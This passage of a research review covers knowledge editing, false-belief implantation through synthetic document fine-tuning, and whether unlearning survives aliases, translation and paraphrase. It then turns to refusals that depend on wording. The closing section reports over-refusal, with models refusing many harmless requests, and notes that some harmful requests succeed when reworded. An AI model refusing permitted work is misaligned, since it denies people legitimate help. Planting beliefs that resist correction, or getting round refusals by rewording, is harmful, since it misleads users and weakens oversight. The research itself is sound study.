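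The last column shows AlphaEdit, which builds on MEMIT. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a matrix P, which removes from a key every direction used by a sample of knowledge that should not change. For a single edit, the AlphaEdit formula in *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) works out to a share of k*ᵀPk / (1 + k*ᵀPk*). If P removes the first direction in the example, the unrelated name gets none of the edit and the alias gets 3/10. The edited name gets only 9/10 because the method also penalises large changes.

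SUIT, Park and colleagues' method, removes from k* the part that the keys for most names share. They checked how much this part matters by measuring how edits affected questions about other, similar subjects. The shared part of the key carried 81% of the effect (by squared length) with AlphaEdit and 2% with SUIT. After 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model, SUIT left 74.2% of the neighbouring facts intact and AlphaEdit left 31.0%.

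An edit can carry over more easily when an alias begins with the edited name. A left-to-right model processes "Prince" in "Prince Roger Nelson" before the other two names, so the edited layer produces the new value there just as it would for "Prince" alone. Later tokens can pick up this value through attention, even if the key at "Nelson" is quite different. The alias "Jack Back" doesn't contain "David Guetta", so an edit to Guetta would get no such help. An alias test made up largely of longer versions of the same name is therefore easier than one made up largely of unrelated names.

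The calculation also shows that an edit can affect facts that should stay the same. In "Prince's mother is", the model processes "Prince" before "mother", so the key is much the same as in a question about his siblings, and the layer's output receives nearly the whole change. The model can still name his mother correctly only if the new value, v*, carries the right information about her, and the penalty in ROME's second step protects that information only indirectly.

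### Six questions about Prince

RippleEdits contains about 5,000 edits, each with test questions of up to six kinds. Park and colleagues used it to test three methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known people and things, made one at a time. They don't name the model in that part of the paper. The table gives the Prince version of each kind of question and the average scores over all 100 edits.

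| Kind of test | Question after the edit | Right answer | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Nicholas Carminowe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.131 |
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.188 |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.256 |
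| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Tyka Nelson | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.074 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before | 0.597 | 0.500 | 0.220 |

After editing with AlphaEdit, the model got every alias question right and every question like the one about Paisley Park Records wrong, although both have the same answer. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so "the founder of Paisley Park Records" is in a sense another way to refer to him. But the name "Prince" does not appear in the question, and the key at the end of "Paisley Park Records" is that of a record label. The edit could still take effect if the model worked out "Prince" internally and passed it through the edited layer in the right form. The two-hop experiments by Shi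 and by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this often fails, because the internal representation has the wrong form or appears after the layer that would look it up.

The zero probably arises because the model has both facts but fails to combine them. In its standard form, RippleEdits keeps a question only if the model answers the questions it depends on, such as who founded the label, and Park and colleagues say they followed the standard set-up.

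The edited model can more easily answer a question about the profession of Prince's sibling, because the question contains Prince's name. The edit can take effect at the usual place, and the model then only has to look up Carminowe's profession, which the edit didn't change. This fits AlphaEdit's score of about one half.

Some of these figures look odd. MEMIT's 0.131 on aliases is far below what others have found. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested 120 edits from the same part of RippleEdits on LLaMA2-7B:

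| Method | Edit itself | Aliases | Profession of Prince's sibling | Founder of Paisley Park Records | Prince's mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

MEMIT's alias score seems to depend heavily on the model or the settings. Not every edit comes with every kind of question, so a perfect score or a zero may be based on only a few questions. In both papers, though, edits often carry over to aliases but almost never to descriptions like "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

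Two methods in Cao and colleagues' tests did better on those descriptions, scoring between 0.24 and 0.45. Both adjust the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. A separate detector determines which prompts an edit applies to, so it may help link a description to Prince. These methods were also less reliable on the edited fact itself, scoring between 0.45 and 0.82.

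### Why success on aliases need not mean propagation

The correct answer to an alias question is exactly the words that the edit taught the model to produce. A model can pass by producing them whenever the prompt looks similar enough to the edit prompt, without working out any consequence of the new fact.

In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The model gave the new answer to 100% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the alias questions, but it answered only 23.7% of the logical-generalization questions correctly. It also gave only 28.1% of the other answers that should have survived the edit, such as Tyka Nelson for Prince. The model may not have known all of these before the edit, but we would expect such a low score if it had mostly learned to repeat the new answer.

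Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that this kind of repetition can succeed on much of RippleEdits. The right answer appears word for word in the edit for 31.9% of the test questions, and for about 46% of those whose answers should reflect the new fact. For example, "Nicholas Carminowe" is the answer to both the alias question and the one about Paisley Park Records.

They therefore scored these questions separately. The table shows the percentage that Llama-3.2-1B answered correctly, counting only questions that should reflect the new fact.

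| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the new fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |

Fine-tuning appears to work very well in the first column but made results slightly worse in the second. Averaging the two would suggest considerable propagation when there was none.

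The 1-billion-parameter model also did poorly on the second kind of question when the new fact was in its prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that many questions are about obscure people and things, so the model may lack the other fact it needs. In that case, a wrong answer is weak evidence about whether the edit worked. Dong and colleagues similarly object that RippleEdits takes its intermediate facts from Wikidata. If the model places a university in a different city than Wikidata does, it can reason correctly from an edit about someone's education and still be marked wrong.

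### Editing in only one direction

An edited fact usually carries over to a reworded question if the question keeps the edited name. In Cao and colleagues' tests on another dataset, LLaMA2-7B gave the new answer to 81% of reworded prompts after ROME edits and 83% after MEMIT edits. This is expected, because the key comes from the subject's name and not from the words around it. But edits can still fail on reworded prompts, since ROME chooses v* to work with particular prompts. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT edits carried over to only 45% of reworded prompts.

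The edit fails on reversed questions for a different reason. "Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling?" doesn't contain "Prince", so the model computes Carminowe's key, and there is no reason for it to be close to k*. Even if it were, the edit wouldn't help, because v* makes the model output "Nicholas Carminowe" and the right answer is now "Prince". Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' small table of weights, a training step on "A is B" changes the row for A but not the row for B.

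*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) used a purpose-built benchmark, BAKE, to test whether edited facts carry over to reversed questions, and found that most existing editing methods had serious deficiencies. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped somewhat, but this works only while the fact stays there and, according to the paper, can also lead the model to make things up.

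*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to diffusion language models can also fail on reversed questions. Even if such a model can predict A from B, an edit fitted to the key for A can fail to take effect when the question supplies B. The paper's remedy is to build keys from both sides of the statement and install both. This amounts to making two edits, much as masked training seems to teach a model two separate facts.

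If W held the fact that Prince and Carminowe are siblings, changing W should have altered the answer in both directions. ROME's edit is more like an instruction to add certain information whenever "Prince" appears. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, take a similar view. They accept that feed-forward weights may store complex patterns, some of them meaningful, but deny that these amount to knowledge. They call the idea that a model recalls facts from such a memory "at best, an oversimplification", and argue that a fuller account must include attention and the arrangement of the layers. ROME's success on direct questions doesn't show that W stores the fact, because an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Cao and colleagues note that tracing where a fact seems to originate is a poor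 guide to where an edit will work best.

### Facts that change when they shouldn't

An edit can fail to reach the facts that depend on it and still damage others. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both problems on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They took edits from RippleEdits, applied them one at a time, and checked two groups of related facts for each edit. These are the percentages for five methods:

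| Method | Should change, and did | Should stay, but went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.47 | 65.92 |
| MEMIT | 58.17 | 65.85 |
| PMET | 58.93 | 66.28 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83 | 71.19 |
| GLAME | 68.23 | 54.46 |
| Average | 62.53 | 64.74 |

On average, an edit changed 62.53% of the facts it should have and spoiled 64.74% of those it should have left alone. The actual damage is greater, because the total behind the 64.74% includes facts the model already had wrong before the edit, which can't count as spoiled.

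Huang and colleagues (a different Huang from the one who studied merged matrices) measured their propagation rate of 62.53% on new lists of related facts, which they built with logical rules and a language model, rather than on the benchmark's own questions. Their percentages therefore can't be compared with Park and colleagues' scores, such as AlphaEdit's 21% on logical generalization.

AlphaEdit spoiled more facts than any other method here, although it is meant to preserve them. This is probably because many of the listed facts, such as the person's nationality, concern the same subject as the edit. AlphaEdit can protect the keys of unrelated knowledge, but not Prince's own key, which it has to change.

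Huang and colleagues also compared edits by how close the related facts' keys were to the edit's key. Edits spoiled more of the facts that should stay the same when those facts' keys were closer, as the formula for the share predicts. Facts that should change were updated best when their keys were moderately close. When the keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers, one change to the weights did not reliably produce them all. These are correlations across existing facts, and the researchers did not vary the keys.

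### Writing out the consequences

If an edit doesn't spread by itself, a developer can work out what follows from it and edit that too. To do this in ChainEdit, Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for rules, such as that someone's mother is usually the spouse of their father, and prompted the language model itself to pick out the ones that hold generally. When a developer edits the fact of who Alice's father is, ChainEdit queries the model for the new father's spouse and edits the fact of who Alice's mother is to match.

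With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised MEMIT's score on logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the share of original edits that succeeded fell from 99.8% to 90.0% and the alias score from 75.7% to 65.8%. Changing both Alice's father and her mother requires the same key to produce two different values, which MEMIT handles badly. With a variant designed for this case, 98.2% of the original edits succeeded and the logical generalization score was 61.5%.

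ChainEdit works out the consequences of an edit in advance and stores each one separately, so facts its rules don't cover stay unchanged. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to infer those consequences itself.

Sometimes it isn't clear what should follow from an edit. If Carminowe becomes Prince's brother, the two might share Prince's mother or Carminowe's. Dong and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity for fathers, and their rules can represent both possibilities, but someone still has to choose between them. RippleEdits assumes that Prince keeps his mother.

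### Training an editor to spread facts

PropMEND, which adapts an earlier method called MEND, is meant to make a single edit carry over to related facts. When a model trains on a new sentence, the learning algorithm computes a change to the model's weights. In both methods, a second network, called a hypernetwork, modifies that change before it is applied. MEND trains the hypernetwork so that the edited model correctly answers reworded questions about the new fact, while PropMEND trains it on questions about the fact's consequences.

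PropMEND raised accuracy from 9.2% to 22.4% on RippleEdits questions whose answers don't appear in the edit, the same gain as putting the fact in the prompt. The best of the other editing methods reached 12.7%.

Liu and colleagues then made a cleaner test from facts that the model was likely to know. They invented people and companies and linked each of them to three real things. A text might say that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States and later lived in South Korea, and a question might ask for the currency of the country where he was born. They edited Qwen-2.5-1.5B and got these percentages:

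| Real things and relations in the question | Without the new fact | PropMEND | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar from the hypernetwork's training | 8.0 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| New things, familiar relations | 6.8 | 34.7 | 59.4 |
| Familiar things, new relations | 10.5 | 33.3 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 17.7 | 51.9 |

PropMEND matched the accuracy of putting the fact in the prompt only when its hypernetwork had been trained on the same relations and entities. Liu and colleagues also tried a hypernetwork about twenty times as large, with more than seven times as many training examples. Accuracy rose to 98.5% on relations and entities seen in training but stayed at 17.8% when both were new.

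When the researchers trained a smaller version on practice questions based on rewordings instead of consequences, accuracy on familiar material fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. Similarly, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that their models could make reversals only after training on the step from B to A. An editor can evidently learn to spread facts, but so far mainly to the kinds of consequence it was trained on.

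### Implanting a fact with many documents

All of these methods start from a short statement. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared AlphaEdit with a different approach, synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting background and likely consequences. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They also tried implanting each fact with a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 that another model had written.

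The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model would use this fact without being asked about it directly, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how long ovens last at a given temperature.

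The models trained on documents used most of the implanted facts in tasks like these, and so did the prompted models. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. We might expect this of an edit tied to a particular phrase, because a request for oven code needn't contain the words whose key AlphaEdit changed.

The prompted models gave up the fact when challenged, while those trained on documents mostly kept it. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The document-trained models often argued back and cited details from their training. In a test of six facts on Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason step by step, up to 1,200 tokens of thinking also did not consistently weaken the implanted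 belief.

The method did much worse with false claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The model still had the original fact, and whether it used that fact or the false law depended on how they asked.

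They also looked for traces of the original facts inside the models. Simple classifiers, trained to use a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones, mostly classified the implanted facts as true. In a stricter test, they put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained classifiers specifically to pick out the false ones. These classifiers still identified most of the false facts, but they missed all of the invented events from after the model's original training and three of the five plausible but false events from before it.

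A model may still believe a fact that is recognisable. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on this difference. However, they had also implanted true facts in the same way to rule out the simplest version of this explanation.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is somewhat unequal, because the documents could spell out many of a fact's consequences, whereas AlphaEdit received a list of single-sentence claims taken from the same description. Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the description also generalised less well than fine-tuning on varied documents, so variety was a large part of the method's success. Some of the apparent propagation may therefore come from documents that state the consequence or something close to it. The main tests also didn't ask about the facts under other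 names or in reverse. Varied documents could help with both if they use several names for the same thing and state the fact in both orders. Testing whether the model makes the connection itself would require keeping an alias out of all 40,000 documents and then asking about the implanted fact under that name.

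## Does deleted knowledge stay deleted under another name, wording or script?

Unlearning means training or altering a model so that it no longer reveals chosen information, whereas editing is meant to replace an old answer with a new one. Developers have reason to want unlearning because European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their work, and some knowledge could help someone build a weapon. The surest method would be to retrain the model without the unwanted text, but this is far too expensive for a large model.

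Gradient ascent, the simplest method that takes less compute than retraining, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. In Zhu and colleagues' small table of weights, doing this to "A is B" would lower the score for B in A's row and leave B's row unchanged. If the model had also learned "B is A" from another text, that association would remain. Likewise, removing "David Guetta is a DJ" would leave "Jack Back is a DJ" in place. Real models share more between names than this table does, so a deletion may partly carry over to other names, but a test that reuses the deletion's wording can't measure how much.

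### One set of facts in seven versions

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Lizzo and Heck used translations to test whether deleted knowledge stays deleted. They took their facts from TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 authors whom GPT-4 invented. A model can learn about these authors only through fine-tuning, so researchers can train a comparison model that never saw the facts they want to remove. Lizzo and Heck used the questions in English, Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, plus versions of the Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples of each translation and passed 93% to 99%.

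The researchers removed 10% of the facts in one language and then tested the model in the others. For each question, the TOFU test compares the probability of the right answer with the probabilities of wrong ones. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios look different from those of the comparison model. It gives a p-value, and the unlearned model passes if that is above 0.1, meaning that the test found no clear difference. These are the p-values for Llama 3 8B:

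| Tested in | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi in its own script | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.040 | 0.154 |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in every version except Hindi in its own script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed only on Hindi in that script, and narrowly failed on the same questions in Latin letters. After unlearning in English, another model, Aya 23, also passed on Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters but failed on both in their own scripts.

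The pass mark exaggerates the differences between some of these results. The native-script Hindi score rose from 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 0.040, so much of the change carried over. A fail also shows only that the model differs from the comparison model, which can result from damage as well as from keeping the facts. Gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's general usefulness score to zero, yet the damaged model had a lower p-value in English (10⁻²²) than the original. Unlearning in English with Lizzo and Heck's method lowered the usefulness score in native-script Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so damage may explain part of that failure.

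The results therefore support the paper's main point, that passing in one language doesn't guarantee passing in another. They are weaker evidence that anyone could get the facts out of the model by asking in Hindi. The share of Hindi questions the model still answers correctly would be better evidence of that.

### Shared and language-specific weights

Lizzo and Heck used their own method, UNLEARN, for these tests. It trains one layer at a time on the unwanted facts, with the other layers frozen, to find a matrix T that represents those facts in the layer's weights W. It then makes a second matrix, T′, by taking out of T whatever overlaps with related knowledge that the model should keep. The new weights are

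W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T,

where α is between 0 and 1. A higher α protects related knowledge better, and a lower one removes more.

The researchers also compared the matrices for different languages and found a large shared part and a smaller part specific to each language. Subtracting the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while subtracting a language-specific part mainly affected that language.

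As a simplified example, suppose a fact is stored as three numbers in the weights, (2, 1, 1). The 2 is used in both English and Hindi, the first 1 only in English, and the second 1 only in Hindi. Unlearning the fact in English subtracts (2, 1, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 1), and the remaining 1 may be enough to affect an answer in Hindi. This would explain why deletion in one language only partly carries over to another. It doesn't explain why deletions carried over better from English than from Hindi, which Lizzo and Heck attribute to the larger amount of English in the training data.

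Some of the forgetting taken as evidence for the shared part could be general damage. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Lizzo and Heck's earlier and fuller account of these experiments, reports that removing this part harms all languages. Lizzo and Heck also acknowledge that they mainly tested one method, UNLEARN, on invented facts that the models had learned through fine-tuning. Models may store real personal information from pretraining differently. Lizzo and Heck chose UNLEARN because it was the only one of seven methods to pass in English on the three models they compared, and a method that fails in English can't show whether a successful deletion carries over to other languages.

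The earlier account reports that unlearning the facts in several languages at once improved the result in every language left out, and that newer models generally did better than their predecessors.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that deletions carry over better between languages that share a script or a family, and that the carryover also depends on the amount of pretraining text in each language. It also shows why researchers have to test a model before unlearning. Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on facts in English, scored 97 on them in English and 86 in German, but only 12 in Chinese. A low score in Chinese after unlearning would therefore be little evidence that the unlearning had worked in that language.

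The side effects of unlearning can also be hard to see when a model is tested in only one language. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) includes a test of removing facts in one language without affecting the others. After unlearning in Arabic, a model scored 0.596 in Arabic on knowledge it was supposed to keep, but averaged only 0.030 on it in the other languages.

Some methods may work better under translation. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports a method that still works when questions about dangerous knowledge are in Spanish or Russian, because the model recognises that they fall within the forbidden subject. However, a model can recognise a forbidden subject and still hold the information.

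### Counting a fact as forgotten only if every wording fails

Even within one language, testing each fact with a single question can make unlearning look more effective than it is. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions about facts for a model to forget, such as details of the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They had language models write 15 paraphrases of each question. After unlearning, they asked the model each paraphrase both alone and after three unrelated questions and answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and a fact counted as forgotten only if no response gave it.

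This worst-case scoring raised measured accuracy on supposedly forgotten facts by up to 43% compared with asking a single question. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, asking nine paraphrases raised it by 6% to 28%, depending on the unlearning method.

The original models' scores rose as well, by 31% on the new questions and 17% on RWKU, because more attempts give any model more chances to be right. If a model has an independent 5% chance of answering each of 15 wordings correctly, it will get at least one right 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54% of the time. Counting a single right answer as success makes sense when the aim is to keep something secret, since a determined person can ask 15 times, but it doesn't mean that the model reliably knows 54% of the facts. The questions also have to be hard to guess, because a model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would almost certainly be right at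 least once in 15 attempts. Singh and colleagues therefore asked for specific names, dates and places.

As in Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests, a single success is good evidence that the model has the information, but failure on every wording is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Singh and colleagues showed this by training unlearned models further on text unrelated to the deleted facts. The table gives worst-case accuracy on those facts before and after the extra training. The last column compares the quality of the unlearned model's general responses with the original's, where 0.5 means equally good.

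| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after further training | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76% | | 0.50 |
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% | 0.22 |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 0.36 |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 0.48 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on facts to keep. Afterwards, the model failed on every wording for 98 of the 100 facts, but it recovered about half of them after training on text that didn't contain them. The information must still have been in the weights, even though none of the paraphrases retrieved it. In WikiProfile's terms, unlearning had caused a recall failure.

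Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, did much better here. It trains the model to answer "No idea" about the deleted facts while keeping its other responses close to the original model's. When the further training used related facts instead of unrelated text, accuracy on the deleted facts rose to 23%, but it rose to only 3% when the researchers had first doubled the amount of unlearning. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and their new questions were only in English.

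### Indirect and reversed questions

Paraphrases usually keep the name of the person or thing. In *OFMU* (2025), Asif and Amiri also tried multi-hop questions, which reach the same fact through two or three steps, and questions in a second language. They used six methods to remove 5% of TOFU's facts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Higher scores mean better forgetting.

| Method | Paraphrases | Multi-hop questions | Second language |
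|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| RMU | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| OFMU | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

All six methods did worse on the multi-hop questions than on paraphrases, and slightly worse still in a second language. The drops are small, between 0.03 and 0.08, and many are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. But they all go in the same direction, which suggests a real effect. Asif and Amiri don't give scores for the original wording on this scale, so we can't tell from the table how much forgetting the paraphrases undid.

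The multi-hop result is a little surprising, since models often fail to combine two facts even when they have both. One possible reason is that a longer question gives the model other ways to reach the answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a deleted fact can be inferred from related facts left in the model, even ones in which the model has little confidence. For example, a developer might delete a woman's birthplace but leave the facts that she was born in the same town as her brother and that he was born in Leeds.

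Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built RWKU, an unlearning benchmark about 200 famous people. Its 13,131 test items consist of 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 adversarial questions of nine kinds, including reversed, synonym and cross-language versions. Jin and colleagues found that unlearned models revealed more on the fill-in-the-blank and adversarial items than on the ordinary questions.

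In Singh and colleagues' newer results, the original model also did better on fill-in-the-blank prompts, scoring 91.0% against 78.6% on questions, so the blanks were easier even before unlearning. Most unlearning methods shrank this 12-point gap. It grew to 14 points with rejection tuning, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know, and to 18 points with in-context unlearning, which only adds instructions to the prompt. These two methods most clearly target the response rather than the stored information, and both left accuracy on the blanks above 85%.

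RWKU is still in use, but its results don't show how much reversal or synonyms matter. According to *Learning What to Forget* (2026), the benchmark combines the adversarial questions into one score, based on the worst response among them. That paper also describes RWKU's original scoring, which counts words shared with the right answer, as a legacy measure, and using a model as judge as preferable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) uses RWKU with the same nine kinds of adversarial question for 100 people.

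A clean test of aliases would use only facts that the model could give under both names before unlearning. Otherwise, a failure to give a fact under the alias might just mean the model never linked the two names.

### The order of earlier training

The same unlearning procedure can also affect models differently if they learned the same things in a different order. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, wrote 40 unsafe requests, each with one refusal and two differently worded responses that complied. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on all three types of response, in six orders. Then they used gradient ascent to remove one of the compliant wordings and tracked the probability of the other.

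In four of the six copies, only the targeted wording became less probable, a result Yu and colleagues call superficial forgetting. In the other two, both compliant wordings became less probable than the refusal. The difference appeared after about five passes through the data and was clear by the tenth.

This small experiment used one model and one alternative wording for each response, and it varied the answers rather than the requests. But the data and the unlearning method were the same each time, so a developer could not have predicted the outcome from the method alone.

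Yu and colleagues explain how training order can matter using a much simpler model, linear regression. Suppose that two versions of it have learned from the same data in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. If Δ₀ is that difference, then after t steps of gradient ascent on the same unwanted data it becomes

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and M depends on the unwanted data and the step size. Ordinary training pulls the two versions towards the same answers on those data, whereas gradient ascent pushes them apart. If M multiplies the difference in some direction by 0.1, each step makes it 10% larger, and after 50 steps it is about 117 times its original size.

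Language models are not linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But in experiments on five models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, different training orders also led to different results within a few steps. Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had learned the unwanted material last.

### What should count as unlearning?

These studies test for different things under one name. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data. If Θ′ is the unlearned model and Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on everything else, the requirement is

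Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ.

Training involves chance, so the same procedure can produce different models, and 𝓛 is the distribution of those models. Dist is a chosen measure of the difference between two distributions, and τ is the largest difference allowed. Yoon and colleagues would use other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for methods that only stop a model from giving certain answers. By their definition, TOFU tests unlearning when researchers use its comparison model, while RWKU tests how well a model suppresses knowledge.

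What counts as a failure under another name depends on how unlearning is defined. Suppose a novelist asks a company to delete one web page that gives her birthplace under her pen name, while other pages in the training data give it under her real name. A model retrained without the first page might still know her birthplace, and might even give it under the pen name if it can link the two. By Yoon and colleagues' definition, a properly unlearned model should do the same. If the aim is to keep her birthplace private, giving it under either name is a failure.

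Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing disclosure is often enough, but not when the data's influence must be removed or the forgetting must survive further training. The facts that returned after GradDiff illustrate the difference. Matching a retrained model's outputs may not be enough either. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) found image classifiers that seemed to have forgotten a category but differed internally from retrained ones.

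If retraining a frontier model for comparison is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues say researchers can use a smaller or partial substitute and disclose that they did, or claim only that the model no longer discloses the information. Yu and colleagues raise a deeper problem. An unlearning method that uses only the unwanted data and ignores the order of earlier training can't make models with different histories all match the same retrained model. They suggest that researchers may have to give up that goal or use methods that need more data or more knowledge of how the model was trained. Their result limits what researchers can claim for the simpler methods, but it doesn't make Yoon and colleagues' distinction less useful.

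Lizzo and Heck argue that even when broader tests are expensive, a fixed set of questions can show only that the model passed those questions, not that the information is inaccessible. They want benchmarks to state which ways of asking they cover, and to add paraphrases, translations and deliberate attempts to recover the information.

A fixed set of test questions needn't be narrow. Singh and colleagues used language models to write paraphrases and judge the answers, which makes it fairly easy to test many wordings of each fact. For a privacy request, the set should at least include every name the person is known by.

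## What follows for safety properties that must hold however a request is phrased?

Safety properties are behaviours that developers want to hold across all requests of a kind, such as declining to help someone build a weapon or answering honestly even if the user hopes for a different answer. Since a model can learn a fact under one name or word order and fail to use it under another, a trained refusal might also stay tied to the wording of its training examples. Researchers have found that models refuse some harmful requests under one wording and comply under another.

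The analogy with facts is loose, however. The fact that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" links one name to one title, and a model fails the reverse question because it can't recall her name. Refusal is a tendency to respond in much the same way to many different requests, and developers train it on many examples. To refuse, a model mainly has to recognise what kind of request it is reading, and it doesn't have to recall anything specific. The request is in the prompt, and models handle reversed statements well when they appear there.

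The analogy is closer when a policy covers something that the user calls by another name. If a pharmacy tells its chatbot to add a warning to every answer about propranolol, customers who ask about Inderal should get the warning too. The chatbot has to link the two names and act on the link. The models fine-tuned on descriptions of Pangolin and other invented chatbots seldom did this.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

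If training ties refusals to particular words, a model is likely to refuse some harmless requests that contain them, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a benchmark to measure it, with 580 prompts of 12 types. Each type includes safe prompts that contain risky-looking words and unsafe prompts for comparison, with labels for the words that may cause a refusal.

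In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how single words affect refusals in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. (This Zhang is not the one who studied two-hop questions.) In harmless requests that a model had refused, they replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations, which lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that played no part in the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points, so the drop didn't come from just editing the request and asking again.

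Zhang and colleagues also added alarming words to the end of 20 harmless requests that one of the models almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points compared with adding neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. It had at least partly misread the meaning of the request, and a person might also wonder why the extra word was there. The synonym experiment is better evidence that refusals depend on wording, because the meaning stayed the same.

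Training examples may teach a model to refuse more than developers intend. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful words from harmful training examples, leaving only their incidental phrasing. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this phrasing than the ones they accepted. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the models had learned to refuse partly from the way harmful requests are usually phrased.

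Over-refusal can be common in sensitive fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts under five framings, asking each of its 12 harmless prompts five times per framing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless prompts between 83% and 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 42% and 62%.

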